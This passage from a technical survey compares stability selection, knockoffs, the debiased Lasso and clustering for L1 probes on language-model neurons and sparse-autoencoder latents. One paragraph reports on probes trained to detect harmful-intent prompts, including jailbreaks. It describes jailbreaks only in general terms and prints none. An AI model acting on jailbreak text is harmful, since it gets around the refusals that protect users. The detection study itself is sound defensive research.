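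The BERT study of machine-written text supplies realistic numbers. Blicharz and Grunwald had 9,216 coordinates, their probe for GPT-4 kept about 74 per fit, and they called a coordinate stable if it appeared in at least 80% of the fits:

$$\frac{74^2}{(2\times0.8-1)\times 9{,}216}=\frac{5{,}476}{5{,}530}\approx 1.$$

The bound does not show that only about one of the 60 coordinates that passed is false, because the 15 fits used cross-validation folds instead of half-samples. The proof requires pairs of fits with no texts in common, but these training sets overlapped heavily. A coordinate that matches a quirk of the shared texts can therefore pass in nearly every fit. To use the bound, the researchers would have to refit on random halves of the data and measure $q$ again.

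The other problem is that activations are not exchangeable, and using half-samples would not solve it. With these numbers, the bound assumes that each irrelevant coordinate has at most a 0.8% chance of entering a fit, but a copy of a relevant coordinate in the next layer could enter far more often. In the three-coordinate example with same-sign coefficients, $x_3$ enters whenever the penalty is weak enough for any coordinate to be selected, so its selection frequency would be close to 1.

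Chen and colleagues, who looked for neurons that predict errors in citations, did use half-samples. They cite the bound and state that it is well below one for their 1.77 million neurons and threshold of 0.6. For that to be true, the average fit must select well under 595 neurons. Counting all 1.77 million neurons in $p$ also makes the bound much lower. If only 10,000 of them had a realistic chance of selection, the appropriate $p$ would be nearer 10,000, and the bound would be 177 times higher. Chen and colleagues' check with shuffled labels can't reveal this problem, because shuffling breaks the link between the label and every neuron, including irrelevant neurons that correlate with relevant ones.

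Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that real data may not be exchangeable. They tested the bound on two genetic datasets with simulated targets, and the number of false selections stayed close to their stated limit of 2.5, although the formula gives 4 for the settings they report. This is encouraging, but the bound may perform differently on activations joined across layers.

### Split votes and random penalties

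Near copies also make stability selection miss important signals. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, studied a signal that the researcher can observe only through several equally good, slightly noisy copies. The Lasso tends to choose one copy per fit at random, so each of $m$ copies has a selection frequency of about $1/m$. With just two copies, each gets about 0.5, so neither passes a threshold of 0.8, even though every fit uses the signal.

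Stability selection can rank a weak coordinate above near-copies of a stronger signal. This has been proved for a simple case with two near-copies and one weaker coordinate. As the data grow and the copies become more alike, the weaker coordinate's selection frequency tends to 1, while each copy's tends to 0.5. In a simulation with ten near-copies of the strongest signal, many weak coordinates were selected more often than the copies, and stability selection predicted worse than the ordinary Lasso for most sizes of the selected set.

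This may have happened to some extent in BERT. For GPT-4, 106 coordinates appeared in at least one fit, and 60 passed the 80% threshold. An average fit kept 74 coordinates, so on average at least 14 came from the other 46. Some of those 46 may be copies that were selected in place of one another in different fits, and a report that lists only the 60 stable coordinates would omit them.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann also proposed the *randomised Lasso*, which multiplies each coordinate's penalty by a random factor in every fit. This helps with a coordinate like $x_3$. When its penalty is high, using it in place of the two relevant coordinates no longer lowers the total penalty, so it is selected less often. They proved that stability selection with the randomised Lasso can select correctly even when the irrepresentable condition fails. The proof requires that the true coefficients are large enough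 and that no small group of coordinates is close to linearly dependent. Near copies violate the second requirement. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller found that drawing fresh random penalties in each fit performed very poorly on highly correlated data.

### Ranking the coordinates first

Two methods proposed in 2025 break ties between correlated coordinates by ranking them before selection. Both rank them with Air-HOLP, which estimates each coordinate's predictive value while accounting for correlations.

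The *Stable Lasso* of Nouraie, Zhu and Muller multiplies the penalty on the coordinate ranked $r$ by $1-1/r$, so the first-ranked coordinate has no penalty, the second has half the usual penalty and the tenth has 90%. They tested it on 100 simulated datasets, each with 100 examples and 1,000 coordinates. The coordinates formed five groups with internal correlations of 0.8 to 0.99, and each group contained one relevant coordinate.

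The Stable Lasso had a median stability of 0.75, on a scale where 0 means chance overlap between selections and 1 means identical selections. The ordinary Lasso had the lowest median of the methods compared. The Stable Lasso was also more accurate than the ordinary, adaptive and randomised Lassos at every threshold. An adaptive Lasso that started from Lasso coefficients was even more stable, but its selections were very inaccurate.

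In *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation*, Nouraie, Smith and Muller (2025) change the data instead of the penalty. They sort the coordinates by rank, subtract from each the part that earlier ones predict linearly, and run stability selection on the remainders, which are uncorrelated. The irrepresentable condition then holds if no original coordinate is a linear combination of others and every relevant coordinate ranks above the irrelevant ones it correlates with.

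In simulations with 50 examples and 500 coordinates, this method improved both stability and accuracy over the Lasso, and it outperformed the elastic net in the scenario that compared the two. Without the ranking, the method still improved stability in that scenario, but its accuracy was zero at every threshold, so a method can evidently be very stable while selecting only the wrong coordinates.

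The condition that no coordinate is a linear combination of the others can't hold when there are more coordinates than examples. With 2,000 examples and 12,000 neurons, the first 2,000 or so neurons in the ranking can reproduce all the others exactly, so subtracting what they predict leaves nothing of the rest. A selected coordinate is also harder to interpret, because it represents only the part of a neuron that higher-ranked neurons don't predict.

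The stability figures for both methods should be read with some caution, because the researchers ranked the coordinates once, using the labels of the whole dataset, and reused that ranking in every half-sample. On gene data from 60 mice, the Stable Lasso raised the highest stability from 0.054 to 0.85, and one gene appeared in every fit. But the top-ranked gene has no penalty, so it would almost always appear, whether or not it was relevant. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller note that fixed unequal penalties tend to increase stability even when they favour irrelevant coordinates. A fairer test would repeat the ranking within each half-sample.

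### Knockoffs

*Knockoffs* are artificial coordinates that serve as a control group. For each real coordinate, the researcher generates a fake one that has the same relationships with the other coordinates but carries no extra information about the label. An L1 probe then receives both sets, and each real coordinate gets the statistic

$$W_j=|w_j|-|\tilde w_j|,$$

where $\tilde w_j$ is now the coefficient of its knockoff. An irrelevant coordinate is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of large negative values estimates how many large positive values are due to chance. The method selects every coordinate with $W_j\ge\tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest value at which

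$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le-\tau\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge\tau\}}$$

is no higher than a chosen target, such as 0.1. This keeps the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of irrelevant coordinates among those selected, at or below the target. The guarantee holds for any relationship between coordinates and label, but the researcher has to know the joint distribution of the coordinates.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to SAE latents from the small model Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. The method needed more examples than latents, so the study kept only the 512 most active of 32,768. Knockoffs selected 129 of those 512 at a target false discovery rate of 0.1.

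The guarantee is weaker than it looks here because Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution, while SAE latents are often exactly zero. One of the top selections was active on only 5% of inputs. A normal knockoff doesn't imitate such a latent well, so the latent may score higher than its knockoff for reasons unrelated to sentiment. The reported accuracy of 77.4% was also measured on the sentences used for fitting, so it doesn't show that the latents predict sentiment in new text.

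Knockoffs test whether a latent adds information beyond all the others, so two informative latents that duplicate each other could both fail. Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations therefore doesn't follow.

Correlation also weakens the test because Enkhbayar's construction makes all knockoffs equally different from their originals, and the most closely correlated coordinates limit that difference. If the coordinates are standardised and just one pair has a correlation of 0.99, every knockoff must have a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original, which makes it hard to tell any real coordinate from its knockoff.

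Even a valid error rate applies only to the link between a latent and the label. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) also selects SAE latents with tests that control false discoveries, and shows that such evidence doesn't generally determine the effect of intervening on a latent.

### The debiased Lasso and inference after selection

The debiased Lasso gives every coordinate a confidence interval, including those the Lasso left out. *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression* (2026) reviews the version that Javanmard and Montanari published in 2014. It adds back the part of the signal that shrinkage left in the errors:

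$$\hat w^{\,\text{debiased}}=\hat w+M c,$$

where $c$ is the vector of scores and $M$ is an approximate inverse of the coordinates' covariance matrix. For uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, $M$ is the identity matrix. In the earlier table of four such coordinates, adding the scores turns the L1 coefficients back into the original covariances.

The estimates are approximately normal if very few coordinates are relevant. The usual theory requires the number of relevant coordinates to be small compared with $\sqrt n/\ln p$, which is only about 5 for $n = 2{,}000$ examples and $p = 12{,}000$ neurons. It would not cover a concept spread over fifty neurons.

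The intervals become very wide when two neurons are near copies. For the pair with a correlation of 0.99, 200 examples and unit noise give a standard error of about 0.5, compared with 0.07 if the neurons were uncorrelated. The true coefficients are 1 and 0, and each 95% interval extends almost 1 either side of its estimate. An auditor can tell from this width that there isn't enough information in the data to identify which neuron matters.

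*Inference after selection* corrects for testing neurons on the same data used to select them, which is an easy mistake to make with a refit. The largest correlation among 12,000 irrelevant neurons will typically be about four standard errors from zero, so an ordinary test on the same data would give a p-value below 0.0001 for pure noise. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) calls this double dipping and describes how to correct it by computing p-values conditional on the algorithm's selection. These p-values can be exact for a linear Lasso with normal noise and a fixed penalty. The paper's examples of neural network applications include image segmentation, saliency maps and attention maps.

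A simpler option is to select coordinates on one half of the data and test them on the other half. This also works for a logistic probe, but it reduces statistical power somewhat because each step has fewer examples.

Neither approach identifies which of two nearly identical neurons is relevant. If the probe selects only the irrelevant one, refitting without the other gives it a coefficient of about 0.99, and a valid test will correctly find that this coefficient is not zero.

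### Selecting clusters of coordinates

Since researchers often can't distinguish near copies using the data, Faletto and Bien propose selecting groups of them. The researcher divides the coordinates into clusters, for example by grouping those with correlations above 0.9, and then runs stability selection as before. A cluster's frequency is the share of fits that select at least one of its members. Ten copies with frequencies of 0.1 each can form a cluster with a frequency of 1. Faletto and Bien prove that the error guarantees of stability selection also hold for clusters.

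One method replaces each selected cluster with a weighted average of its members for later use, and one of its options bases the weights on how often the fits selected each member. Averaging reduces noise. If ten members each have a correlation of 0.9 with the underlying signal and their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of 0.99 with it.

An auditor would then read a table like this one, which uses invented numbers:

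| Neurons in the cluster, with their selection frequencies | Cluster frequency |
|---|---|
| Layer 14: 812 (0.41) and 2044 (0.35); layer 15: 9310 (0.22) | 0.97 |
| Layer 9: 377 (0.93) | 0.93 |
| Layer 20: 51 (0.31) and 4406 (0.12) | 0.40 |

With a threshold of 0.8, ordinary stability selection would report only neuron 377 and miss the most reliable signal in the table. For the first cluster, the auditor should find texts where the cluster's average activation is high, then check whether the three neurons respond to the same thing. If they do, the auditor can describe what they share without claiming that neuron 812 in particular represents the concept.

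The result depends on how the researcher forms the clusters. Two neurons may be highly correlated on parliamentary speeches but unrelated on other text, so it helps to measure correlations on a broader sample too. Clusters can also be too large. If each irrelevant coordinate independently has a 0.8% chance of entering a fit, there is about an 80% chance that at least one coordinate from a cluster of 200 enters. Clusters based on pairwise correlations also don't capture a coordinate like $x_3$, which two others reproduce only in combination.

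### A procedure for reporting a sparse probe

These methods suggest a fairly cheap procedure for anyone who wants to present a selected set as an explanation:

1. Set aside a test set before any selection. Ranking coordinates, choosing the penalty and forming clusters should all use the remaining data.
2. Divide the remaining data at random into two halves, fit the L1 probe to each half, and repeat this 50 times. Keep the penalty and the method of standardising fixed, and repeat any ranking within each half.
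3. Report selection frequencies for all coordinates that appear regularly, including those below the threshold. Give $p$, $q$ and $t$ with the bound, and note that activations probably violate its assumptions.
4. List the close correlates of each selected coordinate, along with the frequency of the cluster they form. A regression of the coordinate on the others can reveal duplication that pairwise correlations miss.
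5. Refit a probe with a mild L2 penalty on the selected coordinates and compare its test accuracy with that of many random subsets of the same size.
6. Fit a dense probe to all the coordinates and report its test accuracy as a practical ceiling.

The signs of the coefficients also belong in the report. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which selects neurons tied to particular languages, suggests replacing any neuron whose sign is consistent in fewer than about 90% of resamples. Descriptions of neurons can also be unstable. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) labels a neuron repeatedly on bootstrap samples and reports a probability for each candidate concept.

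A selection frequency of 0.9 means that a coordinate was selected in 90% of the fits, not that it has a 90% chance of being relevant. The frequency also differs somewhat from the chance that a new dataset would lead to the coordinate's selection, because each fit uses only half the data. In a simulation, *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) found that resampling biases these frequencies.

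Even an arbitrary choice among good coordinates should beat the random subsets in step 5, so removing the selected clusters and refitting the L1 probe is a harder test worth adding.

The dense probe provides a baseline for the accuracy of the short list. In the BERT study, probes restricted to the stable coordinates were 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, while dense probes were 90.5% to 98.8% accurate. Together, the fits that chose those coordinates used all the texts, so the accuracy of the restricted probes may be slightly overstated. A large gap would mean that the dense probe relies on information missing from the list, which an auditor who reads only the list could not examine.

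## Does a sparse feature dictionary give the probe better inputs?

Selecting coordinates more reliably doesn't help much if the coordinates are hard to interpret, as polysemantic neurons are. Researchers have therefore also fitted probes to SAE latents. Several groups have tested whether this works, and their results depend a good deal on what they compared the latents with.

### How an SAE is built

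Researchers train an SAE on a large sample of activations from one place in a model, usually the residual stream at one layer. In the basic design, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out, the encoder computes the latents $h$ from an activation $x$, and the decoder computes the reconstruction $\hat x$ from $h$:

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x+b_E),\qquad \hat x=W_D\,h+b_D.$$

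The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is active only if the activation matches its row of $W_E$ closely enough. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction of one latent. Training adjusts the matrices and the biases $b_E$ and $b_D$ to minimise the average, over many activations, of

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is an L1 penalty on the latents. Training keeps the columns of $W_D$ at a fixed length, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making $h$ small and $W_D$ large.

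This is closely related to the Lasso. If we hold the decoder fixed and find the best $h$ for one activation, the activation is the target, the decoder's directions are the coordinates, and the latents are the coefficients (which can't be negative here). It therefore has some of the same problems as the Lasso. The penalty makes the latents too small, and if two directions are nearly the same, the choice between them is nearly arbitrary.

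Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. A *TopK* SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. A *JumpReLU* SAE sets a latent to zero if it is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged, which avoids the shrinkage. The number of latents is the SAE's *width*, and the average number active per token is its *L0*. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, trained an SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4o with a width of about half a million and an L0 of 64.

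An encoder can isolate a single feature in the pentagon from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which has five features in two dimensions. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the activation has a component of 1 along that feature's direction, 0.31 along each of the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along each of the other two. With a bias of −0.31 on every latent, the ReLU leaves the first latent at 0.69 and sets the rest to zero, so a probe for this feature needs only that one coordinate. A decoder that multiplies the result by 1.45 rebuilds the activation exactly.

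A dense probe on the two original coordinates would also detect the feature perfectly, because its score could be 1 when the feature is present and at most 0.31 when another feature is present instead. The encoder has made the representation sparser but hasn't added any information, and no SAE can, since its latents are a function of the activation. The latents can still help a linear probe. The encoder's nonlinearity may make a concept easier to read, and the probe may need fewer labelled examples if a few latents are enough.

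### The case for probing latents

To probe an SAE, a researcher passes each labelled activation $x$ through the encoder and fits a logistic classifier to the output $h$ instead of $x$. Most studies rank the latents by the difference between their class averages, keep the top $k$, and fit the probe on those, rather than applying an L1 penalty to the whole dictionary. If they use an L1 penalty when fitting the probe, it can only remove latents from those $k$.

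The best argument for this approach is that some latents closely match a labelled concept, even though the SAE was trained without labels. In Gemma 2 9B, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.999. Another, which responds to basketball teams and players, distinguished basketball players from other athletes with an AUC of 0.943.

Researchers can also reuse descriptions of latents when they fit new probes on the same SAE, and public sites such as Neuronpedia already provide some. A dense probe instead gives them one direction for each concept, with no existing description.

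Finally, a dictionary can contain concepts that nobody thought to label. A researcher probing for one concept may find that the most predictive latent responds to something else. Two of the groups discussed below noticed faults in their datasets this way.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether these advantages make probes more accurate. Their 113 yes-or-no tasks included identifying front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and types of cancer. They took activations from the last token at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where ordinary probes worked best. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and had widths of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million.

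Each SAE probe had an L1 penalty and used the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between classes. The baselines were logistic regression with an L2 penalty, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of baseline methods improved test AUC. For each task, they selected the method with the highest validation AUC and then measured its test AUC. Selecting by test AUC would have favored whichever group had more methods. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

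SAE probes might be expected to help more in difficult conditions, so the researchers tried four:

| Condition | What changed | How they compared the methods | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Choice by validation AUC | No meaningful gain from SAE probes |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Choice by validation AUC | No meaningful gain from SAE probes |
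| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain from SAE probes |
| Shifted test data | Translated or altered test text, on 8 tasks | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Logistic regression did better |

They compared methods directly in the last two conditions because validation scores would have been unreliable. Flipped labels also corrupt the validation set, and validation text from the original source doesn't resemble the shifted test text.

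When methods tied on the validation data, which happened often with very few examples, ties went to an SAE probe. Including several SAE probes created more chances to pick one that had overfitted, but SAE probes also lost in a direct comparison of test scores. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar, apart from a few tasks where SAE probes did better. The researchers also tried eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on a smaller model and found no statistically significant improvement with newer designs.

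For almost every task, the AUC kept rising as the probe used more latents, up to the maximum of 512. This suggests that most of these concepts are spread over many latents, at least in these dictionaries.

The "living room" latent is a good match that still generalises badly. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French test sentences because it doesn't respond to the French phrase at all. It detects the English words very well but is a poor detector of the idea of a living room, and this problem could not be found by testing only in English.

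### Pooling over tokens

Using only the last token may have put SAE probes at a disadvantage. In 2024, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, which is called *max-pooling*. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a random sample of their tasks. SAE probes had won 2.2% of the time when both they and the baselines used the last token. They won 19.6% of the time when they used max-pooling and the baselines still used the last token.

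Max-pooling makes sense for latents, since a high value usually means that something specific is present. It works poorly on the residual stream, where a high value along a nearly arbitrary axis means little. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore gave the baselines a better way to combine tokens. If $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, their probe learns two vectors, $q$ and $v$, and computes

$$\text{score}=\sum_t\alpha_t\,(x_t\cdot v),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}}.$$

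The vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ scores it for the concept. The SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7% when the baselines included this probe and validation scores were used to choose between last-token and pooled versions of both the SAE probes and the baselines.

These percentages represent very few wins, matching 1, 9 and 4 out of 46 tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a sample of 60 tasks, but none of the three percentages is possible with 60 tasks, or with all 113, perhaps because some tasks dropped out of the comparison. The drop from 9 wins to 4 still shows that much of the apparent advantage came from a weak baseline.

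All the baselines were dense. The logistic baseline had a coefficient for each of the 3,584 residual-stream dimensions, while the SAE probes had at most 128 coefficients. The study is strong evidence that a sparse probe on latents rarely predicts better than a dense probe on activations. But it doesn't compare sparse probes on latents with sparse probes on neurons, which are the two options for someone who wants a short list to inspect.

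### Neurons and learned features at equal size

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) came much closer to that comparison. Its dictionaries were *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. A transcoder's features are therefore direct alternatives to the layer's own neurons.

They used the same 113 tasks and treated neurons and features identically. For each task, they ranked the coordinates by the difference in class averages, kept the top $k$, and fitted an L1 logistic probe, choosing the penalty on a held-out fifth of the training data. They counted each neuron as two coordinates, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, because the two can mean different things, as they do in the "podem" neuron.

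The table gives average AUCs for five of the models. The last column counts the tasks on which one side led by more than 0.005 when the probe used a single coordinate.

| Model | Neurons, $k=1$ | Transcoder, $k=1$ | Neurons, $k=16$ | Transcoder, $k=16$ | Tasks won (neurons / transcoder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.911 | 79 / 15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 0.907 | 70 / 18 |
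| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.921 | 0.900 | 83 / 13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.913 | 0.882 | 87 / 8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.861 | 0.817 | 0.906 | 0.887 | 83 / 6 |

Neurons outperformed dictionary features in all nine pairings of a model with a dictionary, at every $k$ tested. In a second set of results in the paper, neurons still did better in every model, though by only 0.011 for Llama 3.1 8B at $k=1$. They did better even though the probe had far fewer neurons than features to choose from. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 coordinates after the split by sign, while its transcoder has about 262,000 features.

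Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best layer for each task by its test AUC, which makes all the scores somewhat too high. The L1 penalty also played little part in selecting coordinates. With one coordinate, the size of the coefficient doesn't affect the AUC, and with 16, they had already chosen the candidates by ranking. So we still don't know how an L1 penalty would select from all the neurons or all the features. SAEs trained on the residual stream might also perform differently from transcoders.

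### Two-word phrases

The tasks where transcoders did better were consistently about two-word phrases, such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested 1,500 common phrases, using negative examples that contained only one of the two words. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, a single neuron had an average AUC of 0.891, compared with 0.988 for a single transcoder feature. With eight neurons or eight features, the difference almost disappeared (0.991 versus 0.996).

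They then took the best single coordinate for each phrase from the first six layers and found the text that activated it most strongly. This text contained the phrase 75.6% of the time for transcoder features and 0.0% of the time for neurons. An auditor who read the text that most activates a selected neuron would therefore practically never find the phrase. This fits the earlier finding that several neurons can jointly identify "social security" even though none of them is specific to it.

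Dictionaries can therefore give a probe much better inputs for an explanation even when they barely improve its predictions, but this depends on the dictionary. On Qwen 3 4B, two types of transcoder had similar AUCs, but the strongest example contained the phrase for 21.7% of phrases with one type and only 2.6% with the other. The model's architecture may matter too. Gemma 4 26B-A4B spreads its MLP neurons over many small "experts", and its neurons matched 20.1% of the phrases.

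### Features that are really neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. They call a feature a *neuron feature* if its input and output directions both closely match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% of the dictionary in the 1-billion-parameter model and 37% in the 27-billion one. They were active unusually often, so they accounted for 58% and 83% of all feature activity.

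A probe on transcoder features may therefore often select a feature that is essentially a neuron. The other features are harder to justify as descriptions of the layer. In one type of transcoder, many of them stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, and most did not reappear when the researchers trained the transcoder again.

The researchers also tested whether the transcoder responds to small changes in its input the way the original MLP layer does. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder scored about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone matched the layer equally well, while the remaining features scored only about 0.05. So features for phrases may be easy to name but still reveal little about how the layer computes its output.

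### Unfamiliar data

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected SAE probes to do best on data unlike the training set, because a probe limited to a few clear concepts might ignore most of the small quirks in its training data, all of which a dense probe can use.

They trained probes to detect harmful intent in about 4,000 prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts included *jailbreaks*, texts meant to get around a model's refusals. Some of the harmless ones contained a harmful request inside an innocent task, such as counting the request's words. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks.

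The dense probe reached an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit the training data. A probe on around 20 latents could fit it and also worked well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe.

Part of the problem is that the SAE loses information. A dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations had an AUC 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues suggest other possible reasons: harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and a dictionary can represent misleading patterns just as well as relevant ones.

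The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs because the team had used SAE latents to find and remove quirks in the training data, and the dense probe also benefited from the cleaner data.

### L1 and L2 penalties on latents

Smith and colleagues also used an L1 penalty to select latents directly. They adjusted the penalty until the probe kept about $k$ latents, then refitted it on those latents without a penalty. This generally gave similar results to ranking latents by their class averages.

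Tillman and Mossing used an L1 penalty for latents and an L2 penalty for raw activations, but saw no difference in performance when they varied the type of penalty. Their L1 probes started from a preselected list of latents, usually 1,000.

Both findings suggest that probes with an L1 penalty are no more accurate here than simpler alternatives, so the reason to use the penalty would have to be the list of latents it selects. Because the findings are only about accuracy, they don't show that different penalties would select the same latents.

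Tillman and Mossing report some of the best results for SAE probes. They tested probes on harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Probes on max-pooled latents generally did better than a dense probe on the last token, except on sentiment when there was little training data. For harassment, a probe on ten latents was competitive when it had plenty of training examples.

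The evidence on unfamiliar data was mixed. The researchers trained probes on English text or on one conversation format and tested them on other languages or formats. In two of four cases, the SAE probes did worse on these tests than last-token probes with the same accuracy on familiar text. The study had no attention-style baseline like the one Kantamneni and colleagues used, so some of the SAE probes' advantage may have come from using every token.

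### SAEBench and feature absorption

Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 SAEs with eight measures, including sparse probing on 35 classification tasks. For every SAE, a probe on its latents did clearly better than a probe on the same number of residual-stream coordinates, which scored 0.65 at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. We would expect this if most concepts don't lie along the residual stream's axes. The comparison doesn't test whether latents are better than MLP neurons, which are more meaningful than residual-stream coordinates.

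SAEBench also measures *feature absorption*, a problem that the sparsity rule encourages. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a latent for each concept would have two active latents on the word "pig". The SAE can use just one if the mammal latent stays at zero for pigs. Similarly, a latent for words that begin with S might work for 95% of them and fail on an arbitrary 5%.

A probe can compensate by also selecting latents for the missing words. But its list would then contain a general latent for the letter S and a few latents for apparently random words, which an auditor could easily mistake for errors. In most designs, absorption got worse as the dictionary grew. The Matryoshka design, which learns concepts at several levels of detail, had much less absorption.

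### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of an SAE's performance depends on what it learns. They trained SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B while keeping some parts at or close to their random starting values. In sparse probing with a single latent, these SAEs scored 0.69 and fully trained ones scored 0.72, where guessing would score 0.50. They conclude that size alone can inflate probing scores, because some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance.

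This conclusion seems too strong, because the baselines with random decoders still have trained encoders. A probe uses only the encoder's output, so it can benefit from that training even if the decoder is random. The baseline with a random encoder, which trains only the activation thresholds and the decoder, is a better estimate of chance performance. In one comparison, this baseline scored 0.65, while the fully trained SAE and the SAE with a random decoder both scored 0.70.

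SAEBench reports the same score, 0.65, for ordinary residual-stream coordinates at that layer. Using more random directions helps little. The best of 73,728 random directions has only about 20% more overlap with a given concept than the best of 2,304, the number of residual-stream coordinates. So trained encoders seem to provide modestly better inputs than random directions.

Korznikov and colleagues make a stronger case with artificial data, where they knew the true features. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the 3,200 features and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs mostly recovered the common features. A probe for a rare concept might therefore have no suitable latent to select, even if the SAE reconstructs activations well.

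### Massive activations

Reconstruction scores can also be misleading because of massive activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these can put up to 99.9% of the variance in a model's activations along a single direction. If this direction has a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the remaining variance}\approx\frac{\text{reported unexplained share}}{1-w}.$$

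For Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. Most concepts a researcher might probe for probably depend on that remaining variance. An SAE that explains almost all of the total variance could therefore miss much of the information a probe needs.

The dominant direction also distorts rankings of latents. An SAE can rebuild it from many combinations of latents, and removing one of these latents can badly damage the model's predictions. Lists of the "most important" latents may therefore consist largely of arbitrary pieces of this direction, which another training run would divide differently. Delisle and Tan avoid this by removing the direction before they train the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction.

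This problem probably doesn't explain the negative results of Kantamneni and colleagues or of Smith and colleagues. Both groups used versions of Gemma 2 9B, which was the least affected of the ten models Delisle and Tan studied. The dominant direction accounted for 70% of Gemma's variance, so the reported error would be too low by a factor of about 3, compared with about 890 for Qwen.

### Detection and steering

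*AxBench* tests concept detection and steering, which changes the activations to make the model write about a concept. Simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering.

The steering result is weak evidence about probes because a probe uses the encoder's output, while steering with an SAE usually adds a decoder direction to the activations. A latent could be active on exactly the right text and still have a decoder direction that changes the output in unhelpful ways. Likewise, successful steering would not show that a latent detects its concept reliably.

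### Which comparison supports which claim

The studies seem to disagree less once we separate the comparisons they make:

| Comparison | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probe on latents against dense probe on activations (Kantamneni and colleagues; Smith and colleagues) | The dense probe usually predicts at least as well, and generalises better | Prediction: latents are rarely worth the cost for accuracy alone |
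| Latents against the same number of residual-stream coordinates (Karvonen and colleagues) | Latents do better | Prediction: a short list works better with latents than along the residual stream's axes |
| Transcoder features against the same number of neurons (Shabalin and Piotrowski) | Neurons do better, except on phrases | Prediction: a short list of neurons is usually at least as accurate |
| Text that most strongly activates the selected coordinate (Shabalin and Piotrowski) | Transcoder features often match the phrase, while neurons almost never do | Selection: some dictionaries isolate specific concepts much better |

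A direct test of the L1 penalty would fit one L1-penalised probe to all the neurons in a layer and another to all the dictionary latents for that layer, using the same labelled examples. It would need to compare the probes' accuracy and the stability of the sets they select, and check on a broad range of text whether each selected neuron or latent responds to the concept. Until someone runs that test, a researcher with a good neuron-based probe has little reason to expect better predictions from a dictionary, but may still want one if the selected neurons have no clear meaning.

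## Are dictionary features themselves reproducible?

A probe on latents can only choose among the latents its SAE learned. If another training run would have produced different latents, the probe's selection depends on which run was used, even if the probe itself is stable. There is reason to expect such differences between runs, because finding the latents for a single activation is itself a Lasso problem.

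### A Lasso for every activation

Hold the decoder matrix $W_D$ fixed and ignore the biases. The best latents $h$ for an activation $x$ then minimise

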